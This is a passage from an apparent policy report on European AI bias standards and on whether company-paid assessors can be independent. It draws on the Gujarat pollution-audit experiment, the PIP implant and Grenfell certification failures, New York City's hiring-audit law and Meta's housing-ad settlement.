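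The title of the draft European standard, prEN 18283, suggests that it goes further, because it refers to "requirements for managing bias". But its scope refers to bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer", which leaves out job applicants. Read literally, this would let Marlow argue that the standard does not cover a gap it had noticed and was happy with, because that gap was not "unwanted". Because of the word "and", the standard might also not cover a gap that a customer objected to but Marlow did not. ETUC's summary uses "or" instead, and adds that what the provider and deployer intend must be within the framework of the AI Act.

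Some limit of this kind is sensible because developers often want a system to treat groups differently. A program that looks for breast cancer may need different settings for men and women, and a charity that helps young people into work may want a system that favours them. An engineer can't tell from test results whether such a preference is lawful. If a company deliberately programmed its software to reject women, that would be a matter for equality law, and a guide to finding accidental bias would add little.

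The limit becomes a weak rule when a company can decide after the test which differences it wanted. Marlow might have rewarded night-shift experience on purpose without intending the resulting gap between men and women. A better standard would make Marlow list, before testing, the differences it wants and the reason for each, and treat every other disparity as unwanted. The list would then include the preference for night-shift experience but not the gap, so Marlow would have to investigate the gap. The committee could require this without setting a threshold.

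The reference to the AI Act should help, because the Act requires providers to look for biases that are likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, whether or not the provider wanted them. The scope is therefore defensible if the standard's requirements do the same. If they let Marlow decide both which biases are unwanted and how much bias is acceptable, the standard will require little more than record-keeping.

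The European Commission's criteria for harmonised standards conflict here. Under them, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible and show objectively whether a product complies, but it should also avoid interpreting the law. A committee that set a maximum gap between men and women could be accused of interpreting discrimination law, but leaving the number to Marlow would allow an arbitrary choice. The weak wording may therefore be partly due to the Commission's criteria as well as to company lobbying.

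### The standard that failed its first vote

The quality-management standard, EN 18286, is the only one so far to have gone through the whole procedure for the AI Act. The public enquiry on its draft, prEN 18286, closed in January 2026. To pass, a draft needs votes from enough national members and enough support when CEN weights the votes by population. According to ETUC, prEN 18286 met neither requirement and received 1,288 comments.

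The project editor proposed an answer to each comment. Anyone dissatisfied could ask the working group to reconsider, and the group set aside five days in London in March for those requests. A second vote closed on 11 June, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* confirms that the standard passed. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) reports that the standard was published in July.

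The first vote is good evidence that nobody had complete control. Whoever dominated the working group could not win enough countries' votes, and the objectors forced a revision. The consumer organisation ANEC had also worked on the text from the beginning and argued for clear requirements.

It is harder to say whether the revision made the standard stronger. Under CEN and CENELEC's rules, only participating bodies can see working documents, so outsiders cannot read the objections or trace how the editor handled them. Some countries may have wanted firmer duties and others lighter ones. Many of the 1,288 comments may have concerned only wording, as is common with drafts of this kind. The standard also covers how a company runs itself, and members can agree on a procedure for that without agreeing on what counts as a fair result. Its success is therefore only weak evidence that the committee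 could agree on a limit for bias.

Critics of prEN 18286 got a revision and a second vote because the draft failed its enquiry. Under the fast-track decision of October 2025, the committee could skip the final vote on a bias draft that narrowly passed its enquiry, even if it drew just as many comments. Critics might then see no revision before companies started using the standard. Countries that dislike part of the bias draft therefore have a reason to vote against all of it.

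The same decision created a small drafting group, which is a reasonable way to save time, but the group draws on experts who are already active, and these are mostly people whose employers can spare them. CEN-CENELEC did consult the EU-funded organisations before deciding. A smaller group might also be less likely to settle for the weakest rule, because it goes through fewer rounds of bargaining in which a clear requirement can become a recommendation.

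### What the Ombudsman could and could not change

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the affiliations of JTC 21's experts, its consultants' clients and its meeting minutes, and to do more to balance the interests represented. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry in September with a letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, containing 13 questions for the Commission. In it, the Ombudsman also challenged the Commission's earlier statement that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produce or how they produce it, a position that was hard to reconcile with rulings of the EU's Court of Justice.

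The European Commission then changed its position and accepted that it must monitor the drafting in detail and check the final text, though it still left the technical content to the standards bodies. But it refused to apply the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. It argued that such a requirement would keep AI providers, and their expertise, out of JTC 21.

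That is a good reason to let people with an interest take part, but a poor reason to keep their interests secret. A Microsoft engineer could declare their employer and stay on the committee. In 2025 the Commission also cited data protection and copyright against disclosure. The lists from Britain, France and the Netherlands suggest that data protection need not prevent it, and copyright has little bearing on the name of someone's employer.

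Some of the secrecy comes from people being more cautious than the rules require. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes a code of conduct that says participants may reveal "neither the identity nor the affiliation of other participants". The full sentence, which the European Commission gave the Ombudsman, applies only when someone uses meeting information that is not in the official minutes, and it allows disclosure with consent. Yet one participant believed the rules prevented any discussion of who was on the committee.

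The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. Its decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration. It concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to involve more of civil society. It also suggested ways to get the standards bodies to be more open, which the Commission can decline to follow. Supporters of the committees can fairly cite the decision as evidence that public oversight exists, but it does not settle how much influence companies have over the text of the standards, because the Ombudsman was judging the Commission's conduct.

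### Which remedies have worked

Funding civil society's participation has produced visible results. ANEC has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, leads the group that wrote EN 18286, and ETUC leads the task group on inclusiveness. CEN-CENELEC's *INCLUSIVENESS as a common objective in AI standardization* (2024) also gave that task group the job of proposing indicators that working groups could use to judge their own openness.

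The sums are modest. According to the European Commission, the EU gives ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and ETUC €366,000 for all their work on standards, not just AI. If ETUC put an expert in each of the 34 member countries, its grant would provide less than €11,000 for each. The funded organisations can give a formal opinion on a draft, but ETUC's slides for CEN-CENELEC describe this right as "nice to have" with "limited teeth". National governments could help more, since countries hold the votes. But in the High-Level Forum on Standardisation's *Annexes survey results* (2024), eight of the 14 governments that answered had no contact person to help small firms, civil society or academics take part.

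Publishing affiliations would cost much less, but CEN and CENELEC have not done it. They have offered a website, a dashboard of current projects and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers, none of which would reveal that speakers from several countries worked for the same company. A public list of employers and clients would not stop a company from sending people to several delegations, but it would let other members take this into account before treating seven similar opinions as the support of seven countries.

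The European Commission's review has had the clearest effect on the standards themselves. In February 2025 about a dozen officials examined all the drafts and found problems with how detailed the requirements were and how the standards fitted together. The Commission also rejected ISO/IEC 42001, partly because "risk" there means risk to the organisation, while in the Act it means risk to people's health, safety and rights. The focus on risk to people matters to a rejected applicant, and a company would have had little reason to propose it.

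The Commission's seven representatives on JTC 21 cannot vote and do not draft, and the Commission accepts that it is not allowed to dictate technical content. It can refuse to cite a bias standard that fails to meet the Act, but would find it harder to reject one only because a stricter metric was available. The Commission writes the request that starts the work, so it could ask for separate requirements for hiring, credit and medical systems. A committee might find it easier to agree on definite requirements for each of these.

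It could also ask JTC 21 to publish a short annex to the bias standard listing the thresholds that members proposed and why the committee rejected them. Marlow's customers could then tell whether the committee left out a limit because the right figure depends on the job, or because a few members would not accept one.

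## Whether an assessor paid by the company can be independent

A strict bias standard does little for job applicants if the assessor applies it leniently, and an assessor that Marlow hires has a reason to be lenient. Marlow chooses the assessor, pays it, and can hire a different one next year. The applicants depend on the result but aren't parties to the contract. They can't widen the scope of the test or read the assessor's notes, and in most cases they can't sue if the work was careless.

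An assessor can meet ISO's definition of independence while knowing that a bad result would probably lose it a client. It can also help Marlow without lying. For example, it might test the program only on office jobs because the figures for warehouse jobs look worse, or let Marlow comment on a draft report until a failure is reworded as a suggestion. Desai describes two more risks. An assessor may have helped design the controls it is judging, or it may agree to a scope so narrow that customers mistake a few good findings for approval of the whole system.

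An assessor also has a reason to be strict, because nobody would pay for a certificate that buyers knew was worthless. Researchers have rarely been able to test which motive is stronger, and the best experiment was about factory pollution.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required some of its dirtiest factories to hire an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution and reports to the state's Pollution Control Board. Regulators, auditors and factory owners all agreed that the reports were unreliable, despite seemingly good safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years and could lose them for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

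Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment they ran with the board. It covered all 473 plants subject to these audits in two industrial regions. A random 240 of them went on choosing and paying their own auditors. For the other 233, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
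- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges went back unannounced to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on how well its readings matched the colleges' readings. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

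Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also repeated readings at some of the plants that had chosen their own auditors. For airborne particles, those auditors had reported that 93 per cent of plants were within the legal limit, but the colleges found 59 per cent above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

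False passes were about 80 per cent less common at the plants with assigned auditors, at roughly 5 per cent of readings. Some audit firms worked for both groups of plants at the same time, and they reported more pollution at plants they were assigned to than at plants that had hired them. The improvement therefore can't have come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Certifying individual AI assessors for their skill and good character would not address the effect of who hires them.

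The low fees were another sign that many auditors had skipped some of the measurements. Plants that hired their own auditors reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost about 40,000. A buyer could check a bias certificate the same way, by comparing the assessor's fee with the cost of collecting the data.

About six months after the last audits, plants with assigned auditors polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average than plants in the comparison group. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) Most of the improvement was in water pollution. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. It fell to 0.11 when the researchers capped the highest 1 per cent of readings, though they had reason to think those readings were genuine.

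The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because only the worst polluters cleaned up. They did so because the board mostly reserved its harshest penalties for them. It threatened to close a plant or cut off its power in more than 70 per cent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where it was less than one and a half times the limit. If regulators treated bias the same way, honest audits might lead a company with an impact ratio of 0.30 to fix its program, but not one at 0.75.

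### What carries over to bias audits

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. The changes probably depend on one another. Without repeat readings, an auditor could keep a higher fee and do no extra work. Without random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still bring in clients. And an auditor assigned at a price below the cost of the work would have to do it less thoroughly.

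Weaker evidence supports two of the changes separately. When pay for accuracy began in the second year, the pollution that assigned auditors reported rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation relative to the comparison group. Auditors whose work the colleges had recently checked also became more accurate at plants that had hired them directly. We can't tell from the experiment whether Marlow's assessor would become stricter if a central fund paid it and nothing else changed.

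Auditors in the comparison group were already subject to two popular remedies, a three-year limit and the threat of losing their certificates, and they still passed many plants that should have failed. Either remedy might work better with stronger enforcement, but neither did much when the board rarely looked closely at the reports.

Regulators could easily copy one part of the analysis by checking whether a large share of bias certificates show impact ratios between 0.80 and 0.82. Such a cluster would be reason to investigate, but companies that had honestly tuned their programs to the four-fifths line would produce the same one. The regulator would therefore also need repeat tests, which Duflo and colleagues used to rule out the possibility that plants were really running just below the limit.

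A second assessor could repeat a bias test by running the same applications through the same version of Marlow's program. This would expose invented results, but not applications chosen to make the program look good. Drawing a new sample would expose that choice, but the two assessors' results could then differ by chance. If the true impact ratio is 0.84, two honest assessors who each tested 100 men and 100 women would get ratios at least 0.10 apart more than half the time, so a scheme that paid them for agreeing would mostly reward luck. If each tested 10,000 men and 10,000 women, a difference that large would almost certainly mean that one of them had done something wrong.

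The biggest difference from Gujarat is that a bias assessor may be free to choose the metric, the groups and the type of job. Gujarat's rules fixed the limits, so auditors there had to misreport numbers to help a client. If the standard lets Marlow set its own acceptance criteria, as the ISO/IEC specification on unwanted bias does, a second assessor who followed the same criteria would reach the same favourable result. Random assignment and repeat tests can make an assessor apply criteria honestly, but they can't make lenient criteria stricter.

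### How TÜV Rheinland missed industrial silicone

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold nearly a million defective breast implants between 2001 and 2010. It needed a notified body to approve its quality system and chose TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses PIP*, TÜV Rheinland made 13 checks at PIP's premises between October 1997 and January 2010 and never found a breach of the rules.

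TÜV Rheinland checked PIP's paperwork and procedures, not the contents of its implants. PIP knew when the auditors were coming and hid the cheap industrial silicone it was using in place of the approved medical gel. Jones Day's *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies* (2019) explains that the amount of approved gel PIP had bought clearly did not fit the number of implants it had sold. An auditor could have found this by comparing the two figures in PIP's records. The fraud came out in 2010, when French government inspectors visited after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures.

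AFP's *German certifier in breast implant scandal set for retrial* (2018) quotes TÜV Rheinland as maintaining that the fraud was "undetectable". It is also hard to prove that TÜV missed the fraud because the company was paying it. An assessor paid by the state might have missed the silicone too if it had announced its visits and never compared the records. But the rules at the time required little, and a certifier that wants to keep a client has little reason to do more than the rules require.

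Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had received PIP breast implants in 2008, claimed €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland, PIP's notified body, because PIP was insolvent (CJEU press release, *Judgment in Case C-219/15*, 2017). The Court of Justice held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or go through a manufacturer's business records (Scottish Legal News, *Quality auditors of medical devices under no general obligation to ensure conformity*). But if there were signs that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations (Wery, *Dispositif médical non conforme*, 2017).

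The court also held that notified bodies exist to protect the people who end up with the product. Palmer and Campbell (2017), in *Product Liability Alerter on Schmitt v TUV Rheinland*, point out that the court left the question of whether those people could sue to national law, and Schmitt later lost her case in Germany.

Women in France had more success, but it took much longer. In October 2018 the country's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, overturned a ruling that had cleared TÜV Rheinland. It held that the company had been negligent in failing to review PIP's records of raw materials. In February 2021 an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence ordered the company to pay more than 13,000 women €3,000 each in compensation, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021). Other French appeal courts reached very different decisions that year, according to TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the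 French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023).

The Cour de cassation's *Arrêt n° 299 FS-B* (2023) considered when a certifier's responsibility begins. It partly overturned an appeal court judgment that held TÜV Rheinland responsible for implants sold since April 2001. The appeal court had also found that the fraud started in late 2002 and that an audit in November 2004 should have exposed it. A woman who received her implants before the missed audit may therefore have a weaker claim than one who received them afterwards. In 2024 the Cour de cassation ruled that a certifier can be liable for not making unannounced inspections, or inspections that the circumstances called for, according to Chambers and Partners' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026).

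These rulings give French certifiers a good reason to be careful. They also came eight to fourteen years after the fraud was exposed, and they concerned a product that doctors could remove and examine.

### Who checked the checkers at Grenfell Tower

A fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, killed 72 people in June 2017. It spread so fast mainly because of the tower's cladding, which used aluminium panels made by Arconic with a plastic core. The panels had held a certificate from the British Board of Agrément (BBA), a commercial certifier, since 2008, and in 2014 Arconic sent the certificate to the cladding contractor to support their use on the tower.

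Builders could rivet the panels flat or fold them into boxes called cassettes. The fire classifications that Arconic gave the BBA covered only the riveted form, but Grenfell Tower had cassettes. According to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *The testing and marketing of key products* (2024), the BBA let Arconic negotiate the wording of the certificate. Arconic did not answer the BBA's requests for information when the certificate was reviewed between 2013 and 2015, but the BBA continued to certify the panels. A stricter certifier would have suspended the certificate until Arconic answered, at the risk of losing it as a client.

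The national accreditor, UKAS, was supposed to catch such failings. Its policy was to review each of the BBA's 13 product categories at least once every four years, but it reviewed wall and cladding products only once between 2008 and 2016. It rarely visited without warning. On its visits, it tended to check whether the BBA had followed the steps in its contracts with manufacturers. The contract for Arconic's panels described one of those steps only as "behaviour under fire", so UKAS couldn't tell what the BBA should have done or whether it had done it.

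UKAS was also lenient after the fire. It sent a lead assessor who had worked for the BBA until 2012 and whose work on a cladding product had been part of the single earlier review. Its rules allowed this, requiring a gap of only two years. The assessors said that suitable test data supported the certificate, and failed to notice that there was none for cassettes.

UKAS had similar trouble with BRE, a laboratory that carried out large fire tests on cladding systems. UKAS watched one such test between 2008 and 2016. In 2021 a UKAS assessor wrote a critical report on the laboratory. BRE objected, and UKAS replaced the report with a milder one without consulting the assessor, then withdrew that too. The same assessor returned that summer for the next routine assessment and made numerous adverse findings.

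Like the certifiers it oversees, UKAS charges fees to the organisations it assesses. Certifiers can't switch to a rival national accreditor, but they could do without accreditation because it was voluntary. The inquiry concluded that UKAS "left a great deal to trust" and had no powers beyond suspending or withdrawing accreditation. UKAS normally kept its reasons for doing either confidential, but it has since changed its terms to allow disclosure in cases of fraud or danger to health and safety.

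An accredited bias assessor would not necessarily be better supervised. Marlow's customers would need to know when the accreditor last watched the assessor test a hiring program, and whether the accreditor checked the results or only the procedure.

### What Europe changed after the implant scandal

The EU first tightened its supervision of medical-device certifiers, known as notified bodies, in 2013. Experts from other member states and the European Commission began joining national authorities in assessing them, so outsiders could see if a country was too easy on its own certifiers. The Commission also recommended unannounced visits to manufacturers at least once every three years.

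The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 went further by requiring a joint assessment before any notified body could be designated and an unannounced audit of each manufacturer at least once every five years. Lead auditors generally had to leave a client after three consecutive years. For the riskiest devices, notified bodies had to check, where appropriate, that the materials a manufacturer had bought matched the number of devices it had made, a comparison that would have exposed PIP. Manufacturers still chose and paid their notified bodies, but had to disclose whether another had already turned them down.

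Stricter supervision reduced the supply of assessors. The number of notified bodies for medical devices fell from about 80 to about 60 in the years after 2013, as some lost or gave up their designations. When the new regulation began to apply in May 2021, only about 20 had been designated under it. By October 2022 manufacturers had applied for roughly 8,000 certificates and received about 2,000. In March 2023 the EU extended the deadlines from May 2024 to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the type of device.

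The delay also had drawbacks for patients. Some manufacturers threatened to withdraw useful devices, and others could keep selling devices approved under the old rules for several more years. A government that demanded highly qualified bias assessors straight away might also end up with only a few approved firms, a long queue and pressure to postpone the rules. It could reduce that risk by starting with one use, such as hiring, and adding others as more assessors qualified.

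### When company-paid testing works

Company-paid assessment works tolerably in many fields, and the PIP breast implants and Grenfell Tower are famous because certification failed. Makers of electrical goods pay for most of their own safety tests, and household appliances rarely electrocute anyone. Shipowners pay the societies that inspect their ships, and most ships don't sink. Anyone who rejects company-paid assessment altogether has to explain these results.

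Visible failures help keep a paid assessor independent. A kettle that catches fire leaves evidence, and a certifier that approved many such kettles would soon be known for it. Liability then makes the failure expensive for the certifier. After the tanker *Erika* broke up off Brittany in 1999, French courts held the classification society that had certified it partly responsible for the damage.

Insurers and repeat buyers can also check on assessors. In the 1890s, American fire insurers helped fund the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories, because they paid for the damage from electrical fires. A ship is hard to insure unless a recognised classification society has approved it. A supermarket chain that orders from factories every month can stop accepting an auditor's certificates if the factories that auditor certified keep sending it bad food.

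Reputation alone is less reliable. Duflo and colleagues expect it to work better where a few large assessors dominate a market, but note that even in such markets in the United States, it did not keep quality high without public oversight. They cite a comparison between a credit rating agency paid by the companies it rated and one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

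Most of these conditions are weak for bias in hiring. A woman Marlow's program turns down sees only her own rejection, which could have many causes. If she doesn't know she was wronged, she won't sue, and an insurer that pays no claims has no reason to ask for a better assessor.

Employers are repeat buyers, but they never meet the suitable applicants whom the program rejects. They would therefore learn from experience to value precision, the measure on which Marlow's program looks best for women.

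Bias is easier to see in some other uses of AI than in hiring or credit. A face recognition system that keeps rejecting darker-skinned employees at an office door will quickly cause complaints, and a doctor may eventually learn that a skin-cancer detector missed a tumour. Chatbot users can compare its answers to opposing political requests and publish the answers. Company-paid assessment should work better for these uses, because outsiders have some chance of catching a careless assessor.

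### Ways to separate the assessor from the client

The remedies have very different amounts of evidence behind them.

| Remedy | Evidence | Difficulty for bias audits |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning assessors by lot | Part of the package that Duflo and colleagues tested | Needs several competent assessors to draw from |
| Paying them from a common fund | Part of the same package | Someone must collect the money and set a fee that covers the work |
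| Rotation | Gujarat already had a three-year limit, and false passes were common | A new assessor has to learn a complicated system |
| Repeat tests by someone else | Part of the package; some auditors became more accurate after a recent check | The second assessor needs the same version of the program and suitable data |
| Pay for accuracy | Reported pollution rose when it began | Small samples would reward luck |
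| Liability | French courts ordered compensation for women with PIP implants, but years later | Applicants rarely learn that they have a claim |
| Published reports | Mostly indirect: confidentiality hid certifiers' failings from buyers before Grenfell | Companies may keep unfavourable results secret unless the law requires publication |

Assigning assessors by lot addresses the conflict of interest most directly, because an assessor can't win Marlow's business by being lenient. Marlow could still offer the assessor other work, so the rules would also have to ban assessors from consulting for the company before or after the assessment. An assessor might keep the same client for two or three years to avoid learning a new system every time. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for financial auditors for the same reason.

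The Federation of American Scientists' clearinghouse is the existing plan closest to a common fund. At the other extreme, the Center for Democracy and Technology lists proposals to place outside assessors within AI companies. These assessors would see more of how a system works but would spend their days with the people they were judging.

Repeat tests would probably be the best first step for a government with little money. It could let Marlow hire its own assessor, then retest a random fifth of certified programs and publish any large differences in the results. Programs change often, so the law would have to require Marlow to keep a copy of the version the assessor tested. More frequent assessments would also help, although they would not remove the conflict of interest if the company still paid the same assessor. Desai mentions a new certification for AI agents that includes a retest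 every quarter.

The full package doesn't have to be expensive. Duflo and colleagues put its gross cost in Gujarat at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits of cleaner air and water at about $7,300, though they call both figures tentative. Testing Marlow's program on thousands of job applications would cost more, but one test could serve hundreds of employers.

The harder problem is getting companies to accept such a scheme. If certification is voluntary and Marlow can choose between an assessor drawn by lot and one it picks itself, it will probably pick its own unless buyers can tell the certificates apart. A law could remove the choice, or a group of large employers could do so by refusing to buy hiring software unless its maker paid into a common fund, accepted whichever assessor the group drew, and let every member see the report. The employers would have to instruct the assessor to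 look for suitable applicants the program had rejected, because they would never learn of those applicants from their own experience.

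## What happened when outsiders checked bias requirements

Three American schemes have expressed a bias requirement as numbers or procedures and let an outsider check it. New York City makes employers publish yearly audits of their hiring tools. A court settlement made Meta, which owns Facebook, change how it shows housing advertisements. The online lender Upstart agreed to let a civil rights law firm test its lending model. None produced a formal certificate, but they show how such checks work in practice.

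### New York's audits without a pass mark

The hiring audits come from New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, which has applied since July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen job applicants or decide promotions must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates about the tool. Under rules that a city department adopted in 2023, the auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two. Neither the law nor the rules set a minimum ratio, so an employer with a ratio of 0.30 complies as long as it publishes the figure.

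If a tool gives scores, the auditor calculates what share of each group scored above the median for everyone in the sample. The employer's pass mark may be much higher. Suppose half of the men and half of the women who apply through Marlow's program score above the median, but a customer with a high pass mark passes 20 per cent of the men and 10 per cent of the women. The audit would show a perfect ratio of 1.0, but the customer's ratio would be 0.5.

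According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the city left auditors to decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough study of the results. Two of the researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, a campaign group. The team knew of no public register, so it spent hundreds of hours searching company websites. By early November 2024 it had found 116 audits, in 44 reports from 31 organisations. Of these audits, 53 per cent included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together.

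The real ratios could be worse, because 83 per cent of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose an audit covers 1,000 men, of whom 600 pass, and 1,000 women, of whom 500 pass, so the impact ratio is 0.83. Another 200 applicants did not state their sex. If all 200 were women and all passed, the ratio would rise to 0.97. If they were all women and none passed, the women's selection rate would be 500 out of 1,200 and the ratio would fall to 0.69. When Gerchick and her colleagues made this extreme assumption for the audits that gave enough information, 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The figure was 28 per cent when they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest.

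Some audits used data that could not reveal bias. The rules let auditors use test data if a tool has too little historical data, and at least one auditor used scores from a random number generator. Random scores will show roughly equal results for every group, however the tool scores real applicants. Auditors may also pool data from several employers. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted reports on HireVue tools that seem to have included some of the same results, so an applicant to JetBlue could not tell what results the tool had produced at JetBlue.

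Auditors didn't even calculate impact ratios the same way. An impact ratio shouldn't exceed 1, but 54 per cent of the audits contained one that did. Auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison, partly because the rules let them leave out groups that make up less than 2 per cent of the data. A bias standard with a more complicated metric would need to define it very precisely for different assessors to get consistent results.

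One auditor also declared that tools had "passed", although the law has no pass mark. It did so even when it lacked demographic data on the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool.

### How employers decide whether the law applies

The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means.

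If an employer bases 40 per cent of its decision on the score from Marlow's program, 30 per cent on an interview and 30 per cent on experience, it needs an audit. It no longer needs one if it changes the weights to 30, 35 and 35, even though the program might still affect thousands of people. Few employers write down such weights, so a manager can often argue that the recruiters' own judgment mattered more. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) describes employers as having "unfettered discretion" over whether the law covers them.

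Early studies found few audits. Researchers counted 19 in the first six months. In 2024 Wright and co-authors reported finding only 13 different audit reports and 13 notices to candidates on the websites of 391 employers. They called the problem "null compliance", because the absence of an audit did not prove that an employer had broken the law. One employer without a posted audit may have no automated tool, another may have a tool but give more weight to interviews, and a third may depend on its tool and ignore the law. Only someone with access to their hiring records could tell the three apart.

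This discretion could also make the published results look better than the tools are. Publishing an impact ratio of 0.60 gives rejected applicants evidence for a lawsuit, and an employer can avoid publishing it by deciding that the law doesn't apply. In the reports that Wright and co-authors collected, 96 per cent of the impact ratios were above 0.8. (This is compatible with the later finding that about half of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8, because a single audit can contain dozens of ratios.) Nobody knows how much lower that percentage would be if employers with worse figures had published them.

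### How well the city checked

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and can seek penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called its enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

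The department therefore missed faults in documents it already had. It had not followed its own written procedure or consulted the city's technology office. It also depended on complaints, but when the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department.

The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to train staff, route complaints properly and, where appropriate, interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools. Demonstrations would help with null compliance because an inspector could see how much recruiters rely on a score. In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, DCI Consulting expects stronger enforcement as a result, though the firm sells bias audits and would benefit from it.

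The department has become more active in general. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department's new commissioner, Sam Levine, who came from the Federal Trade Commission, has more money and staff and is taking a more aggressive approach. In the City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026), the council also ordered a study of how automated tools affect employees. Neither change adds a passing score to the hiring law, and employers still decide first whether it covers them.

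### Meta's numerical targets

Meta had much less room to decide whether its requirement applied. In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued the company over housing advertisements on Facebook. According to the department's page on the case, *United States v. Meta Platforms*, it alleged that Meta's algorithms relied partly on characteristics such as race and sex to decide who saw the ads. Even if a landlord asks Facebook to show an ad for a flat to everyone nearby, an algorithm may show it mostly to white users because it predicts that they are more likely to click.

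A federal court approved a settlement the same month. Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, then the maximum under the Fair Housing Act, and agreed to build what it called the Variance Reduction System. While an advertisement runs, the system compares the people who have seen it with the people who could have seen it. It then raises or lowers Meta's bids on the advertiser's behalf, which changes who sees the advertisement next.

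"Variance" here isn't the quantity that statisticians call by that name. It starts from each group's share of the eligible audience, meaning the users who fit the advertiser's criteria. Meta weights these users by how many advertisements of any kind they saw in the previous 30 days. It then compares each group's share with its share of impressions, or showings, of the housing advertisement:

variance = ½ × the sum of the differences between the two shares, ignoring minus signs

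Suppose the eligible audience for an advertisement is 15 per cent Black, 20 per cent Hispanic, 55 per cent white and 10 per cent other, but the groups' shares of impressions, in the same order, are 10, 15, 65 and 10 per cent. The differences are 5, 5, 10 and 0 percentage points, so the variance is 10 per cent. To match the eligible audience, Meta would have to move one in ten impressions from white users to Black and Hispanic users.

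In January 2023 Meta and the Justice Department agreed on the share of housing advertisements that had to stay within a variance of 10 per cent and the share that had to stay within 5 per cent. The consulting firm Guidehouse checked the results every four months. Its fifth report, *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), covers May to August 2024.

| Variance limit | Target, ads with 300 or more impressions | Result | Target, ads with more than 1,000 impressions | Result |
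|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 90.2% of ads | 93.7% | 91.7% of ads | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta beat every target by at least three percentage points. A target as precise as 56.8 per cent was probably based on what the system could achieve, not on a view of how much skew is acceptable. The targets also allowed nearly a fifth of the larger advertisements to miss even the looser limit on race.

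Meta proposed Guidehouse as the reviewer and paid it, but the Justice Department had to consent. Guidehouse recalculated the variance from totals that Meta supplied, and its figures matched Meta's. It also built artificial data to examine the steps behind those totals, including the estimate of race. Meta doesn't record race but infers it from surnames and postal areas. Guidehouse found that the results were sensitive to how confident Meta had to be before assigning someone to a group, but accepted Meta's cut-off of 50 per cent as normal practice.

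In July 2023, after the first of these reviews, Meta announced in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* that an independent reviewer had verified its compliance. A company with a bias certificate would make much the same announcement.

### What outside tests of Meta added

A match between Guidehouse's figures and Meta's shows that Meta did the arithmetic correctly, but not that the totals were right. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) point out in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta’s Ad Delivery* that Guidehouse had no access to Meta's internal data and ran no advertisements itself. The researchers ran their own advertisements as ordinary customers.

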